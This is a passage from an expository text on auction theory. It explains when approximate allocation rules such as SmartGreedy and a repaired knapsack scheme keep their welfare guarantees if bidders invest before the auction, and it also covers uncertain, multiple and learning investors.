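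Such externalities do no harm to the guarantee if they are small enough. Let $W_{\text{alg}}$ be the welfare the rule reaches before the change, and $W^*$ the highest possible. A rule with a guarantee of $\alpha$ keeps it under investment if and only if every confirming change satisfies

$$W_{\text{alg}} + E \;\ge\; \alpha W^*.$$

The others can therefore lose at most the amount by which the rule exceeded its guarantee. In the example, the rule reached the optimum of 1.01 before A invested, so it exceeded its guarantee by about 0.01, far less than the loss of 1.

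The condition is necessary because the investment may cost exactly enough to leave the bidder's profit unchanged. Investing then changes net welfare by $E$ alone, to $W_{\text{alg}} + E$. The highest possible net welfare is at least $W^*$, because the bidder could have kept its old value. If the condition fails, net welfare after the investment is therefore less than $\alpha$ times the optimum.

To show that it is sufficient, we need only check investments that just break even. Raising the cost of a profitable investment until the profit disappears lowers the net welfare achieved by the amount of the increase, and lowers the highest possible net welfare by at most that amount, so the ratio of the first to the second gets worse.

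Suppose a bidder would lose without investing, has a threshold price of $p$, and can pay $c$ to reach a value of $p + c$. We can split the investment into two steps. In the first, the bidder's value rises to $p$ at no cost, and the ordinary guarantee applies. In the second, the bidder pays $c$ to add $c$ to its value. The second step leaves the bidder's profit at zero and the highest possible net welfare unchanged, so only a confirming externality can lower the ratio.

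Bidder 3 in the greedy example has a threshold of 12.1. With a value just above that, it wins alone, and welfare is 12.1 out of a possible 22, or 55%. If it instead paid 987.9 to reach a value of 1,000, it would break even and net welfare would still be 12.1. A larger investment cannot make the result worse, because the greedy rule has already excluded the others.

Checking the exact condition requires knowing $W^*$, which is hard to compute in the problems where sellers need approximate rules, so Akbarpour and colleagues offer a simpler test. If a rule has no confirming negative externalities at all, its guarantee is the same with investment as without. They call such rules XCONE ("excludes confirming negative externalities").

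A rule that passes the test can still encourage bad investments. The greedy rule passes it, yet bidder 3's investment lowered net welfare from 22 to 13. The test only ensures that such investments cannot push net welfare below the fraction the rule already guaranteed.

### Testing the knapsack rules

A monotone rule for bidders that win or lose passes the test if no bidder can change the others' outcomes without changing its own, a property economists call non-bossiness. Choosing the best result from several monotone rules that pass the test gives another such rule.

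This explains the earlier example in which combining two monotone rules produced a non-monotone one. One of the two rules served Y, worth 10, only while X reported less than 5. When X, which was already winning, raised its report to 5 or more, the others lost 10 in value, so that rule fails the test.

The greedy rule passes because neither a rise in a winner's value nor a fall in a loser's value removes anyone from the group served. If a winner's value rises, the winner only moves up among the bidders already being served, so the group stays the same. If a loser's value falls, the seller may get further down the ranking before it has to stop, so it serves everyone it served before, and possibly more. Serving only the most valuable bidder also passes, because that rule is non-bossy. SmartGreedy picks the better of these two results, so its guarantee of one half still holds when bidders can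 invest before the auction.

Under SmartGreedy, a winner that raises its value can still change who else wins, as in the earlier example, where bidder 3's higher report caused bidder 1 to win too. This externality is positive, so the guarantee still holds.

The greedy rule has no guarantee by itself. But if no bidder takes up more than a fraction $s$ of the capacity, it reaches at least $1 - s$ of the highest welfare, with or without investment. For example, if no bidder needs more than 5% of the capacity, the guarantee is 95%. The FCC's clock auction for television stations also passes the test, provided that its software always finds a way to fit a station when one exists.

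#### Repairing the scheme that comes within 1%

The scheme by Briest and colleagues can come as close to the optimum as the seller likes, but it fails the test, and its guarantee with investment can be 0. It compares groups of bidders by their capped and rounded reports, so a bidder that reports an enormous value can make the scheme choose a coarse step size, which rounds small bidders' reports down to 0.

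Akbarpour and colleagues give a family of examples. In one of them, the scheme guarantees about 99.2% and there are 128 bidders. One is the investor, one has a value of 2, and the other 126 have a value of 1 each. The investor fits with either the bidder worth 2 or all of the 126, so it wins in both cases and its price is 0. At first its value is 0, and the scheme serves the 126 bidders. Suppose it can spend 65,536 to raise its value by the same amount, which breaks even. The scheme then compares these groups, among others:

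| Rounding step | Investor counts as | Best group | Rounded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | Investor and the 126 | 32,894 | 65,662 |
| 2 | 65,536 | Investor and the bidder worth 2 | 65,538 | 65,538 |
| 4 | 65,536 | Investor | 65,536 | 65,536 |

The scheme picks the second row. After subtracting the cost of the investment, net welfare is 2 out of a possible 126. Adding more bidders worth 1 each brings the ratio as close to zero as we like.

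To repair the rule, the seller breaks ties by a fixed order and never serves a bidder whose value rounds to zero, which makes the rule for each step size non-bossy. The seller then chooses among the resulting groups by their true totals instead of their rounded totals. In the example, the seller picks the first row, and net welfare is 126.

The repaired rule passes the test because it picks the best result from a family of rules that pass. It keeps the original guarantee because it chooses from the same family of groups and takes the one with the highest true total. It is slower, since the seller has to try more step sizes, but computing time still grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A seller of knapsack capacity can therefore protect its guarantee against investment and still find a near-optimal allocation quickly. Akbarpour and colleagues note that the same repair works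 for other problems the original scheme covers, such as scheduling jobs with deadlines.

### Uncertain investors and lotteries

An investor may not know what the other bidders will report, or even its own value after investing. Akbarpour and colleagues proved that this uncertainty does not change the guarantee.

The proof adjusts the cost of an investment so that the profit is the same in every case. Suppose a bidder can pay 1 to raise its value from 0 to 4, and its price is equally likely to be 1 or 5. Before costs, it gains 3 if the price is 1 and nothing if the price is 5, so its average profit is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. Now suppose the investment costs 2.5 when the price is 1, and the bidder receives 0.5 for making it when the price is 5. The average cost is still 1, but the profit is 0.5 in both cases. The guarantee for investors without uncertainty applies to each case, so it also applies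 to the average.

A lottery can lose its welfare guarantee when bidders invest before the auction, even if it has no externalities. Suppose a seller flips a coin and either finds the efficient allocation or serves nobody. This rule has no externalities and guarantees half the efficient welfare on average. If the only bidder can pay 2 to raise its value from 0 to 3, its expected return is only 1.5, so it does not invest. Net welfare is 0, although investing and serving the bidder for certain would yield 1. The guarantee with investment is therefore 0, because the lottery halves the return on the investment but not its cost.

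The same problem can arise without a coin if the seller can give a bidder half of the item. The theorem requires that a bidder's value for each possible outcome can vary separately. It therefore covers bidders that either win or lose, but not the advertiser in the earlier sections, because a single number determines its value for every quantity of viewers.

### Several investors

If several bidders can invest at the same time, even VCG can lead to a poor outcome. Akbarpour and colleagues give an example with three bidders. The seller can serve any one of them, or bidders 2 and 3 together. Bidder 1 has a value of 10. Bidders 2 and 3 each have a value of 0, and each can raise it to 9 at a cost of 1.

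If both invest, they win and net welfare is $18 - 2 = 16$. Each pays $10 - 9 = 1$ and makes a profit of 7. If neither invests, bidder 1 wins and net welfare is 10. This is also an equilibrium, because a bidder that invested alone would still lose to bidder 1 and would waste its investment of 1.

In the worse equilibrium, each bidder correctly judges that investing alone would lower net welfare, from 10 to 9. The outcome is bad because improving it requires changing two decisions, and each bidder controls only one. Under VCG, whatever a bidder believes about the others' investments, its most profitable choice also maximises expected welfare net of its own cost. Under a rule that satisfies the condition on confirming externalities, that choice is only guaranteed to achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best result the bidder could have brought about.

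Akbarpour and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that the best combination of investments is always an equilibrium under VCG. If a monotone rule is non-bossy and has a guarantee of $\alpha$, some equilibrium preserves that guarantee, but others may be worse.

Tomoeda asked whether a designer can rule out the worse equilibria. If bidders can invest only before the mechanism runs, no efficient rule can do so. The result is more positive if they can also invest afterwards. In the example above, bidders 2 and 3 could wait to invest until they had won. Winning would then be worth $9 - 1 = 8$ to each of them, and their combined bids of 16 would beat bidder 1 without the two coordinating beforehand.

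Someone may then invest too early in order to win. In a simplified version of Tomoeda's example, a city must choose between two uses for a vacant lot. Each use has one supporter, who would value it at 10 after an investment that costs 8 for the first use and 5 for the second. The second use is better, with a net value of 5 instead of 2. But if the first supporter has already spent the 8 and the second has spent nothing, the city compares the first use's value of 10 with the second's net value of 5 and chooses the first.

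If the winner paid nothing, the first supporter would gain 2 by investing early. Under VCG, the same supporter would also have to pay 5 and would lose 3. Tomoeda calls a rule "commitment-proof" if nobody can gain by paying in advance to raise their value by the amount paid. When people know each other's costs, every equilibrium is efficient if and only if the rule is commitment-proof. All truthful rules are commitment-proof, and so are some efficient rules whose payments always sum to zero, a property that efficient truthful rules cannot have in general.

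### Investors that learn

The results for a single investor assume that it picks the most profitable investment, which requires it to know or estimate its price. Akbarpour and colleagues argue that bidders may learn this price from past auctions. *From Best Responses to Learning* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) studies how well an investor does while it is still learning.

In this model, the investor takes part in a long series of auctions and chooses from the same set of investments each time. The other bidders and the capacity may change from round to round, and the investor sees only its own profit. Its regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best single investment, chosen in hindsight, in every round. Known algorithms keep the average regret per round close to zero over a long series, whatever the other bidders do.

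An investor's small mistake can cause large losses for others. Suppose the capacity is 1 and the seller uses SmartGreedy. A needs slightly more than half of the capacity, B and C need exactly half each, and all three have a value of 1. The seller serves B and C for a total of 2. If A spends 1 to raise its value to a little over 2, it wins alone and net welfare falls to about 1. A loses almost nothing, because its price is just over 1, so its price and investment together roughly equal its new value.

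Net welfare is still about half of the optimum in this example. Li and colleagues proved that, in general, if an investment earns the bidder $\delta$ less than the best one, net welfare is at least $\alpha$ times the optimum, minus $\delta$. If the investment had cost $\delta$ less, it would have been as profitable as the best one, so the ordinary guarantee with investment would apply. Adding the $\delta$ back to the cost lowers net welfare by $\delta$.

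Summing this over all rounds shows that total net welfare is at least $\alpha$ times what the best fixed investment could have achieved with efficient allocations, minus the investor's regret. The regret per round becomes negligible, so a rule like SmartGreedy keeps its guarantee of one half in the long run.

The guarantee is much weaker if we compare the investor with someone who could choose the best investment separately in every round. With $k$ possible investments, it drops to $\alpha/k$, and even an efficient allocation rule cannot guarantee more than $1/k$. For example, if only one of ten investments is useful in each round, picked at random, the investor can only guess and will be right a tenth of the time.

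Li and colleagues left open what happens when several investors learn at the same time, including whether learning would help them avoid equilibria like the one worth 10 instead of 16.
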